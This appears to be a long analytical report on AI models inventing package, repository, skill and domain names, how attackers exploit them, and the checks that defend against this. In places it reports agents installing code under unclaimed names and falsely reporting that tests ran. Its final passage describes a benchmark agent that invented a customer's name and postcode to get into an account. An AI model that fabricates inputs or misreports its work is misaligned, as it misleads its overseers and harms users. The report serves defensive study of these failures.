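An agent that looks for documentation or connects to an online service may have to produce a web address. In *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how often models invent addresses. Unit 42 built a system that wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, including one that asked for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. Two models answered the prompts at three levels of randomness and produced 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and another 0.6% led to sites that security systems already classed as malicious.

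The 37% does not estimate the rate in everyday use, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, and counted only answers that contained an address. Both models were small, inexpensive versions released in 2025, yet 44.6% of one model's addresses led nowhere, compared with 27.5% of the other's. Larger models, or agents that can search the web, may do better.

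An attacker could not take over most of the dead addresses. Almost half (49.7%) pointed to a missing page on a real domain, and 39.5% used an invented subdomain, such as a "billing" prefix before a company's real domain. Only the domain's owner can create those pages and subdomains. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,600 addresses, were on phantom domains, which are root domains that nobody had registered. A root domain is the part of an address that a person buys, such as example.com.

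Unit 42 also reports "approximately 250,000" registrable phantom domains, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. Each address has only one root domain, so 87,600 addresses can contain at most 87,600 unregistered root domains. Unit 42 says it listed only unregistered domains, so domains that already had owners should not explain the difference. Unless the larger number counts something else, it appears too high.

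### Whether attackers got the domains from models

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations and reports that it predicted malicious ones 18 to 51 days in advance. The cases it describes have lead times of 23, 35, 40, 45 and 51 days, but none of 18. In the 51-day case, the models produced addresses on a domain that resembled the name of a national postal service's app. Someone later registered the domain and used it for a copy of the service's website that offered a malicious Android app.

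Unit 42 concludes from these cases that attackers are already exploiting domains that models invent. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that models can predict some of the domains phishers will choose. Phishers often combine a brand with a word such as "login" or "business", and models do the same. A watch list with tens of thousands of plausible names would probably match some malicious registrations even if no attacker had consulted a model. Unit 42 gives no registration rate for similar names that the models did not produce, so the effect of the models' suggestions is unknown.

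In the 23-day case, the attacker left a project folder from an AI coding assistant on the server. The folder is good evidence that the attacker used AI to write the phishing kit, but it does not show how the attacker chose the domain. Unit 42 also identifies no victim who reached any of these sites through a model's answer.

Two other cases weaken the conclusion further. The domain with the 35-day lead had been registered before, so it might have been in the models' training data. In the other case, an attacker registered a domain on April 1, 2025 that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and Unit 42's system generated the same name 11 months later. Unit 42 treats this as confirmation that models and attackers produce the same names, but one of its two models was not released until June 2025, and a person could easily have thought of the name without a model.

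Palo Alto Networks sells protection against phantom domains and promotes its products in the article, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as active. Its warning about reputation filters holds however the attacker finds the name, because a newly registered domain has no record of abuse and a filter that relies on past reports may let it through. Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target because a person on a phishing page still has to enter a password or download a file, while an agent may act on the page without anyone making a decision.

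### Agents that installed unclaimed names

A separate experiment offers more direct evidence that agents at real companies install software under previously unclaimed names. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents read the site. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They found 8,265 of these files, including a longer version that some sites also publish. On 120 sites, a file referred to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

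The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that it came from a Fortune 500 company and that a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

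It is unclear how many of the 120 sites contained names that a model had invented. TechRadar also lists renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and other human mistakes as possible causes. The installs would have been equally dangerous whatever the cause, because the agents took the names from a company's own documentation and ran code from whoever had registered them.

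## Why the check should come before release and use an outside source

The attacks on packages, repositories, skills and web addresses all depend on someone acting on a name before comparing it with a reliable record. The argument for a release check has four premises:

1. Current models still fabricate.
2. Some of the actions that follow have effects that nobody can undo.
3. People and simple filters can't recognise a fabrication by looking at it.
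4. A model that judges its own output tends to repeat its error.

The check has to happen before release if models keep fabricating and some of the damage is permanent, and it needs an outside source if neither a reader nor the model can recognise a fabrication. Four other proposals would make such a check unnecessary if they worked well enough: waiting for better models, detecting harm after release, running everything in a sandbox, and asking a person to approve each action.

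### Waiting for better models

Churilov found that leading models invent package names about as often as commercial models did in 2024. Yuan and colleagues tested whether larger models, less randomness or more recent training would prevent invented skill names. Size helped in some model families. On 4,000 prompts, Ministral-3's rate of invented names fell from 51% with 8 billion parameters to 30% with 14 billion. The largest model in that comparison, Nemotron-Cascade-2 with 30 billion parameters, still invented 11% of the names it gave.

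Changing the randomness setting mostly changed which invented name appeared. For a skill called retellai-common-errors, GLM-4.5 suggested retellai-troubleshooting, retellai-debug and fix-retell-ai at different settings, but never the real name. More recent training didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7's training data extends past the December 2025 release of the Agent Skills standard, yet 36.7% of the distinct names it recommended without web search were invented.

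Better models leave fewer fabrications for a check to catch, but they will still lack whatever people publish after their training ends.

### Detecting harm afterwards

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the complete earlier state. The person or system responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And the changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider. If an attacker's package has already sent a company's customer records to an outside server, the third condition fails, and a backup cannot make the records private again.

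Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 62.1% in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data, and 21.5% in the highest, for effects that nobody can reverse. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. The review was not independent, but it suggests that the first labels overstated how easily the tools' effects can be reversed.

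Undoing a change can also cause new damage. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what another person had written since.

Catching an error after release also depends on someone noticing it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) defines a silent failure as an action that takes effect in the wrong way without raising an error. Some coding agents edit files by line number, for example replacing lines 40 to 52. When Althoubi shifted the text by one line before the edit, this method silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to match the surrounding code exactly never failed silently, because they either found the right place or returned an error.

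Few developers keep the records they would need to find such failures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. Tools for undoing the damage are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

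*POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps for an agent's action and shows them before anyone approves the action. Earlier systems record what an agent does and reverse the steps if something goes wrong, so a person can inspect the reversal only after the damage. POLAR's approach is useful for changes that have a recovery path, such as edits to a file under version control. Logs are also worth keeping alongside a release check, because every check misses some errors.

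### Running everything in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. It can contain malicious code that has passed every other test, which comparing names cannot do. Althoubi designed the check in *Look Before You Leap* for agents that make mistakes, and recommends a sandbox against agents that try to evade it.

Sandboxes are harder to maintain when agents do varied work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. Installing a package or cloning a repository usually requires network access, and often credentials. When Yuan and colleagues had Claude Code install their harmless placeholder skill, the agent ran in a sandbox but had a GitHub access token. A malicious skill could have tried to misuse that token without leaving the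 sandbox.

A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from reporting that tests passed when they never ran, and the user or the next agent will receive that report. Code that depends on an attacker's package may do no harm in the sandbox and then run on a company's servers after a developer accepts it.

People also check less carefully when they rely on a sandbox. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Some interviewees also paid less attention to requests there. Less scrutiny is reasonable for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox, but not for output that leaves it.

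### Asking a person to approve

A reader often has only the model's own explanation to judge an answer by. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well such explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score weights right and wrong answers equally, and does the same for answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 50%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot.

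Most of the readers in this study were other language models. In a small comparison, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help. Adding the results of an outside fact-check helped on factual questions, but the fact-checker was a stronger language model, not a database.

Checking for misspellings doesn't help much either, because most invented skill names, like most invented package names, don't closely resemble real ones. Yuan and colleagues found that the typical invented name was six single-character changes from the nearest of 22,805 real skill names, and that a misspelling filter could have caught only 9.3% of the invented names.

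Approval prompts also give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

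Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval in which researchers replaced one permission prompt during a coding task with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that reviews each tool call blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

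Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands in the test were also obviously dangerous, while an install command for an invented package looks ordinary, so neither percentage predicts how many fabrications a person or this automated check would catch.

Developers' accounts also suggest that they give permission prompts limited attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third had become less careful over time.

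People are better at judging whether an action is part of the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They had a plain description of each action that included the recipient or the amount of money, details that a shell command often lacks.

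Human approval remains useful for purchases, deletions and messages, because no registry records what a user wanted. A program can look up whether a package exists and who published it, and the approval prompt could display the answers.

### Asking a model to check its own output

Yuan and colleagues tested self-checking by asking seven models whether particular skills existed. They mixed real names with invented ones and measured balanced accuracy:

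balanced accuracy = (share of real names accepted + share of invented names rejected) / 2

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when most names are invented. If 90% are invented, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. The models' balanced accuracy was 51% on names they had produced themselves. They rejected about 91% of the invented names but accepted only 10% of the real ones. A release check based on these answers would block most fabrications, but also nine out of ten real skills.

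Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model repeats the reasoning that produced the name. But the models scored only 53% on names that other models had invented, so a simpler explanation is that they had no reliable information about which skills exist. The researchers also point to a larger gap in ordinary accuracy, which was 32.2% on a model's own names and 46.6% on other models' names. This gap is weak evidence that models are especially bad at spotting their own errors, because a model that nearly always answers "no" gets a higher accuracy whenever more of the names are invented.

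*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives better evidence that models overlook their own errors. It placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer, so a lack of knowledge couldn't explain the difference. Across 14 open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that the models often failed to correct errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models train on many more examples of self-correction, so the problem may be smaller in current systems.

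Showing the output to a model in a new conversation, where it looks like someone else's work, might help with this. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this method but does not measure the blind spot directly. A new conversation still gives the model no new information about a registry. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that asking a model to revise its answer without new evidence has much the same effect as asking it to answer again.

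Self-correction works for some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains, especially in multi-step reasoning, and more stable gains when the model could consult outside resources. A model can recheck a calculation from the numbers in front of it, but it needs an outside record to check whether someone has published a skill. The fourth premise therefore holds for facts that depend on an outside record, but not for every kind of error.

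### Self-refinement, retrieval and voting

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether different defences would make four open-weight models invent fewer skill names. In self-refinement, the model received its own recommendations and removed any it could not verify. In retrieval, a program found the ten real skills closest in meaning to the request, and the model had to choose from that list. The first three columns of figures show the share of distinct recommended names that were invented. The last two show how often the model named the right skill when one existed.

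| Model | Invented, no defence | Invented, self-refinement | Invented, retrieval | Right skill, no defence | Right skill, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 65.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 11.4% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 18.0% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |

Self-refinement reduced the average rate of invented names only from 40.8% to 33.2%, mostly by removing recommendations. The share of prompts with no recommendation rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. Ministral-3 recommended nothing for 99.3% of prompts, and the share of invented names among its few remaining recommendations rose.

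Retrieval reduced the average to 3.2%. Some invented names remained because a model can fail to follow an instruction to choose from a list. A program that looked up each name after generation would have stopped these too, since the researchers used the same kind of lookup to identify them.

But even with retrieval, no model named the right skill more than 16% of the time. The share of prompts with no recommendation fell from 73.9% to 68.0%, so the retrieval results don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that the defence makes agents safer mainly by making them answer less. The models recommended real skills more often, but usually the wrong ones. A lookup can establish that a skill exists without showing that it suits the task.

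The researchers also tested voting across their 12 configurations. Accepting a name only if at least two configurations produced it removed 92.8% of the invented names but kept 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring at least three configurations removed more than 98% of the invented names and kept 21.9% of the real ones. The 92.8% figure may be wrong because it comes from the same totals for shared names that conflict with the results for individual configurations. Some configurations used the same underlying model, so their agreement was not independent.

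Voting has a more serious weakness as a security measure, because it accepts the invented names that several models produce, and those are the most valuable for an attacker to register. The same rule would have accepted all 104 package names that Churilov's five models had in common.

### Where to place the check

A check during generation can stop an error before the model builds on it. In *SAFE* (2026), a separate verifier compares each reasoning step with the evidence and returns feedback when a step fails. Errors are easy to correct at this point because nothing outside the model has changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly notes that a system can always discard part of an agent's text but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. However, a check at this stage may spend time on names that never reach the final output, and the model can still introduce a new error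 later.

A check done before a tool runs can examine the exact command or arguments and still prevent the action. Althoubi tested this with 9,930 shell commands, four fifths of them invalid. Checking the syntax and whether the named program was installed caught half of the invalid commands and stopped no valid ones. Adding a comparison of each command's options with the program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but stopped 10% of valid commands because the check had missed some real options. The median check took less than 3 milliseconds.

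Althoubi's check compared program names with those installed on the machine, a list that outsiders can't add to by registering a name. They can do that in a public registry, so a package needs a stricter test than whether it is listed there. An agent that can install software, send data or spend money should still have its output checked before it acts, because that is the last chance to prevent an effect that nobody can undo.

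Statements of fact, reports of finished work, and commands that a user might copy from a chat may never pass through a tool call, so they need a check before a user or another agent receives them. Holding the text back for this check delays responses in chat products that normally display words as the model writes them.

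## Checking names and addresses against the right record

Anyone can add a name to a public registry, so a check on a package, repository, skill or web address has to establish more than whether the name exists. The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract every name from the commands, code and text in the output.
2. Normalise each name, so that it matches what the installer will look for.
3. Look the name up in the record that governs it.
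4. Compare what the record describes with what the user meant.
5. Inspect the age, owner and history of whatever has that name.
6. Allow the name, replace it with a verified one, or hold the output.

### Extracting and normalising names

Churilov extracted only the first package after each `pip install` and skipped requirements files and installers such as uv and yarn. Missing some names is acceptable in a study, but any name that a release check misses goes to the installer unexamined. A check on an agent should therefore read every argument of the tool call and open any file that lists packages to install.

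Extracting too much causes false holds. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a check for small coding models that developers can run on their own machines. Their first version searched the whole answer and mistook ordinary words such as "github" for packages. It gave up on 55 of 70 prompts (79%) because it kept finding package names it took to be invented. When they restricted the search to code, it gave up on 33 of 58 (57%), and after they added a table of import names, on 86 of 300 (29%). They also fixed a software mismatch in the last version, so the table may not explain all of that improvement.

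The table is necessary because a package's import name can differ from its package name, as with cv2, which is the import name of opencv-python. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* tested 1,134 code samples for ordinary programming tasks, and the only missing names were cv2 and dateutil, both import names of real packages. A plain lookup would have produced only false holds on those samples. Modules that come with the language cause the same problem. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as inventions raised measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

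Raj and Sahu consult their table only when PyPI has no package under the name. If an attacker registers cv2, PyPI returns the attacker's package, and the check examines that package instead of treating cv2 as opencv-python. But when the table applies, their check marks the original name as real. It would be safer to replace cv2 with opencv-python in an install command, because the command would otherwise fetch whatever someone later publishes as cv2.

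A release check should normalise names by the installer's rules. PyPI ignores capitalisation and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, while an npm name with a scope, such as @scope/name, has to stay whole. Yuan and colleagues used looser rules for skills, including splitting joined words and changing "&" to "and". Those rules keep a study from overcounting invented names, but a release check that used them could approve one name while the installer fetches another.

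### The record that governs a name

| Name in the output | Where to look it up | What a match does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Package in an install command | The registry or company index that the command will download from | Whether it is the intended package, and whether its publisher is trustworthy |
| Import in code | The packages that the project has declared or installed | Whether the project declared the right package |
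| Code repository | The project's official website or documentation, to find the owner's username | Whether the current contents are safe |
| Agent skill | The marketplace's list of exact identifiers | Whether the skill suits the task and is safe |
| Web address | The organisation's own list of domains, and the domain's registration record | Whether someone has compromised the site |

Looking in the wrong registry can make an invented name appear real. Yuan and colleagues searched PyPI and npm for 5,669 invented skill names and found that 851 (15.0%) belonged to software packages. A check that accepted a match in any software registry would have passed all 851 as valid skills.

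A lookup can also fail, so Churilov recorded each name as existing, absent or unknown, with "unknown" covering timeouts and server errors. Churilov counted a name as absent only if it was missing under two lookup methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A release check can't take that long, but it should hold an unknown name until a lookup succeeds. It should also detect special entries, such as the placeholders that npm puts in place of removed malware, which make a name appear to exist when there is no usable package.

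A saved copy of the registry avoids network failures but goes out of date. The PyPI list that Liu and colleagues used for PackMonitor had 706,618 names, while Churilov counted about 857,000 in July 2026. Checking against the older list would reject many legitimate new packages, along with any new malicious ones.

### Existing packages that nobody meant

The Python package tabula exists, but developers extracting tables from PDF files usually want tabula-py. The command `pip install tabula` would pass an existence test even though it installs the wrong software.

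Raj and Sahu designed a second layer for such cases. Their first layer checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, estimates whether the package is suspicious. It uses eight features of the name, such as its length and similarity to popular packages, and two of the registry entry: the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. When either layer flags a name, the model tries once more with greater randomness. If that fails, a larger model takes over.

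Of 300 prompts, 228 (76%) led to clean code: 186 on the first attempt, 28 after a retry and 14 with the larger model. "Clean" means that the detector raised no flag, so this figure does not show how many fabrications it missed. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 prompts it received. Raj and Sahu attribute this to both models belonging to Meta's Llama family and often inventing the same names.

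Across 385 runs, the detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for packages that existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as attackers' registrations or low-quality lookalikes, but did not audit them. Of the 90 flags, 54 involve names that are also correct import names of known packages, including faiss, tabula and skimage. The name pil accounts for 36 of these, and `import PIL` is the correct way to load the widely used package Pillow. Raj and Sahu do not report how many of the names came from install commands, so the number of dangerous recommendations could be much smaller than 90.

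The line `import tabula` is correct in a project that has installed tabula-py, even though the names differ. The most direct way to check that an install command names the package the user meant is to find the command in the intended project's official documentation and compare the two names.

### Age, owner and history

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* expresses the evidence about a name as a probability that the model invented it, whether or not an attacker has since registered it. Its starting values are:

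| Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Absent from PyPI, but one character away from a real name | 0.99 |
| Absent from PyPI | 0.98 |
| Lookup failed | 0.50 |
| First published in the past 180 days, with only one release | 0.40 |
| First published in the past 180 days, with no author named | 0.30 |
| First published in the past 180 days, with an empty or one-word summary | 0.25 |

If several rows apply, the detector uses the highest value. The organisation running it can set thresholds, for example sending a name to a person for review at 0.20 and blocking it at 0.90.

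Each probability is the mean of a beta distribution, α / (α + β), where α stands for confirmed inventions and β for false alarms. A recent package without an author starts at α = 3 and β = 7, which gives 0.30. One false alarm lowers the probability to 3/11, or 0.27, and 20 lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. An absent name starts at α = 98 and β = 2, so a few false alarms hardly change the probability.

The researchers chose the values for existing packages by judgement, and the test provides little evidence for them. In 1,734 code samples, these rules produced ten flags, all for two young packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. The researchers did not establish that either was malicious, and some prompts had asked for pyzenith by name. An empty author field is also a weak warning sign, because current Python packaging tools often store the author's name in another field with the email address.

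Raj and Sahu's classifier has a similar weakness. The two features of the registry entry accounted for 82% of the total importance it assigned to its ten features. A simple rule, flagging a package only if it had neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link, performed about as well as the classifier on small test sets. But PyPI's public interface usually doesn't show the maintainers, and an attacker can add a GitHub link for free. So good metadata should not be enough to approve a package, although bad metadata is a reason to hold it.

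The creation date can provide stronger evidence if it is compared with the date the model's training ended, because a model cannot have learned about a package that did not exist yet. If the name came from the model's memory, and not from the user, a file or a search result, and the package was created after training ended, then the name was probably a guess that someone else has since registered. A check should also consult databases of known malicious packages, but these list only packages that someone has already found.

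### One install command with three names

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a script that extracts tables from PDF reports and displays them in a dashboard. The agent prepares the command `pip install pdfgenius tabula chartcraft`. The registry details below come from the two studies above, and chartcraft's age is as of May 23, 2026.

| Name | What the record shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| pdfgenius | No package on PyPI | Hold and remove from the command |
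| tabula | An existing package, but not the PDF tool that the developer needs | Replace with tabula-py and check the new name |
| chartcraft | A dashboard package, 65 days old, with two releases and no author named | Hold for review |

Under the thresholds above, pdfgenius's score of 0.98 is enough to block it. It doesn't need a replacement, because tabula-py can extract the tables. The score for chartcraft is 0.30, so a person should review its creation date, its publisher and where the agent got the name. The package may be a legitimate new project, but the developer did not ask for it and an established dashboard package might do the same job. If tabula-py passes its own check, the agent can run `pip install tabula-py` while the developer decides about the dashboard.

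An existence test would have stopped only pdfgenius, which was unregistered and so could not have installed anything that day. Without any check, pip would have rejected the whole command because of that name, and the agent might then have removed it and installed the other two. Stopping pdfgenius is still worthwhile, because the command could end up in a file and run again after someone registers the name.

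### Oracle poisoning

An oracle is the record that a check treats as the truth, and oracle poisoning means corrupting that record. An attacker can do this to a public registry by publishing a package under a name the model invented. The result of the existence test then changes from "absent" to "exists", although the model's mistake is the same.

Automatic retries can make this worse. Suppose a check accepts any package that exists and has the model try again when a name isn't in the registry. It will reject invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless for the moment, and accept the first one that an attacker has registered. Limiting retries helps, but the check also needs evidence that an attacker can't produce just by registering a package.

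Poisoning can also affect training. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly prompts a model, collects the package names it produces and has an oracle label each one as valid or hallucinated. Training then makes the hallucinated names less likely and preserves the valid ones. If an attacker has already registered a hallucinated name, the oracle labels it valid, and training preserves the dangerous recommendation. Removing the package from the registry later does not undo the training.

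Churilov notes that this precondition is uncommon, since only about 1% of invented names became real packages within six months. An attacker could still choose the names that models repeat most often. A training team could reduce the risk by using a registry list from before the model's release, excluding packages with malware records, and reviewing recently added packages before labelling them valid. An old list would mislabel legitimate new packages as invented, so the team would need to handle those separately.

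### When searching the web helps

Searching the web first largely prevented wrong repositories in tests by Spira and colleagues, but it did not prevent invented skills in tests by Yuan and colleagues. For example, 49.4% of the distinct skills Claude Sonnet 4.6 named did not exist, even though it could search the web.

The two results are compatible because the searches had to answer different questions. A developer who asks for DeepTutor means a specific, popular project. A search is likely to find its GitHub page, whose address includes the owner's name, HKUDS, so the agent can copy the address instead of guessing it.

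A web search for an invented skill name such as file-system-operations only confirms that the phrase means something. Yuan and colleagues write, "Web search runs the wrong check." An agent looking for a skill should instead query the marketplace for the exact identifier and accept an empty result.

Telling an agent to search is also less reliable than making it search. Spira and colleagues recommend changing the tool that fetches repositories so that it won't run until the agent has searched. The tool should also compare the address it receives with the one the search found, because an agent could search correctly and still write the wrong owner in the address. An attacker's copy may appear in search results too, so a link from the project's official website is better evidence than a matching title. For librepods, the genuine repository had about 26,000 stars, so a new copy with almost none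 should have raised suspicion.

### Web addresses

The check should first identify the root domain. Only the owner of example.com can create billing.example.com, but anyone could have registered example-billing.com. Hosting services such as github.io are exceptions, because each customer controls a separate subdomain. The Public Suffix List, which web browsers also use, identifies many of these services.

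The next step is to compare the domain with those listed in the intended organisation's official documentation or the company's own supplier records. Public registration records are less useful for this because they often omit the owner's name. They usually show the registration date, however, so a check can hold an unfamiliar domain that is only weeks or months old. Unit 42's cases do not establish a safe minimum age. An old registration date does not prove that a domain is safe, because an attacker can buy an existing domain and keep its original date.

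A missing page on a genuine domain is usually an ordinary error, so a check can correct or remove the link without treating it as an attack. The check should hold any link to an unregistered root domain, even though it leads nowhere, because a saved link would become dangerous once someone registered the domain. The check should also examine every redirect before the agent follows it, since an approved address can forward to a different domain.

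### Preventing invented names during generation

PackMonitor prevents a model from writing any package name that is not on a list. After the model writes `pip install` in a code block, PackMonitor sets the probability of a next piece of text to zero if adding it would produce something that could not become a listed name. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

The table compares PackMonitor with other defences by the rate at which recommended packages did not exist. Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor, retrieval and self-refinement on five models, using prompts designed to make the models invent packages. They tested fine-tuning on two models, using prompts from Spracklen and colleagues. Djire and colleagues tested eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four programming languages. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

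| Defence | Study | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | Liu and colleagues | 3.3–8.4% | 0% |
| Retrieval | Liu and colleagues | 3.3–8.4% | 3.3–5.9% |
| Self-refinement | Liu and colleagues | 3.3–8.4% | 2.0–7.6% |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder | Liu and colleagues | 16.1% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama | Liu and colleagues | 26.3% | 10.3% |
| Retrieval | Djire and colleagues | 29.7% | 18.1% |
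| Self-refinement | Djire and colleagues | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Always choosing the most probable continuation | Djire and colleagues | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Contrasting the model's early and late layers | Djire and colleagues | 29.7% | 38.0% |

PackMonitor produced no made-up package names because it prevents the model from writing an unlisted name where the restriction applies. It added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to the average response. The restriction covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not requirements files or complete agent workflows. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's probabilities for each piece of text, which providers of closed models may not offer.

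A listed name can still be the wrong one. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to choose another that begins the same way, which could belong to an unrelated package or one that an attacker has registered. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the resulting package was the right one. They found no change in scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, as expected, since PackMonitor only intervenes in install commands. Fine-tuning, by contrast, reduced DeepSeek-Coder's score on the same test from 72.6% to 45.7%.

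In Djire and colleagues' tests, retrieval reduced inventions by an average of 10.7 percentage points in Python and more than 20 in Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript it increased them by 12.7 points, and seven of the eight models got worse. The researchers suggest that the npm index or the way they searched it needs a closer look.

They also gave the models prompts that asked for invented packages by name, as a user might after copying one from a web page. Retrieval worked better than most other defences here, but invented packages still made up between 11.4% and 87.2% of the packages the models recommended with it, depending on the model and language. So a check should cover names from the user as well as names from the model.

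### Approved lists, pinned versions and waiting periods

An organisation can avoid depending on a public registry by keeping its own list of approved packages. An attacker cannot add a package to that list just by publishing it, so the list resists oracle poisoning better than a copy of all PyPI names does. PackMonitor can also use such a list. However, someone has to review each new package, and developers may look for ways around the list if reviews take too long.

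Pinning means recording the exact version of each package to install, preferably with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. It ensures that the installer receives the same file that was checked. It does not help if the project chose the wrong package to begin with, because a project can also pin an attacker's package. An agent could install packages from a reviewed lock file, which records these pins, without checking their identity again, but any change that adds a name should go through the full procedure.

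A waiting period blocks packages until they reach a certain age, to give security researchers time to find malware. It would have stopped the install that came within an hour of researchers registering names they had found in companies' llms.txt files. It works less well against an attacker who registers a name early and waits. A seven-day rule would have allowed chartcraft, at 65 days old, and pyzenith, at 156 days. Organisations can set a longer wait for unfamiliar packages than for new versions of packages they already use, because a new version may contain an urgent security fix.

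### What registries can do

Registries can reserve names that models often invent, as they already do for some misspellings and removed malware. PyPI has a list of prohibited names. The 104 package names that all of Churilov's models invented would be a reasonable place to start.

Registries cannot reserve every invented name, because most of the invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues found came from a single configuration, and new models will produce new names. Reserving a name can also block a legitimate project from using it later. Registries could block fewer of these projects by reviewing requests for reserved names instead of refusing them all.

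For code repositories, Spira and colleagues suggest preventing different owners from using the same repository name, or registering likely wrong addresses in advance and redirecting them to the genuine project. Banning shared names would interfere with forks, the copies that developers routinely make to work on one another's projects, because forks normally keep the original name. Redirects for popular projects would be less disruptive, but GitHub would have to keep adding them as new projects became popular.

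## Invented inputs and false reports of work, and checking them against records

A check can compare a package name with a public registry, but no registry lists what a customer typed into a chat or whether an agent ran a test. The records for checking claims about those events come from the session itself: the user's messages, the results tools returned, and the surrounding software's log of the calls it carried out.

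### An invented customer

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up accounts and change orders. The rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything.

In one episode, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent, running the model GPT-OSS-20B, called the lookup tool with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, neither of which the customer had given. The tool gave the agent access to an account. τ-bench scored the episode as a success because it compares the final state of the shop's database with the expected state and does not check how the agent identified the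 customer.

Sah and colleagues recorded an integrity violation whenever an agent made up a tool input or used an identifier that had not come from the simulated environment. Their table shows such violations in 93.7% of shop episodes for GPT-OSS-20B and 45.9% for the smaller model GLM-4-9B. Elsewhere the paper wrongly describes the 93.7% as a share of safety violations. That share would be 100%, because the table shows no other violations for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop.

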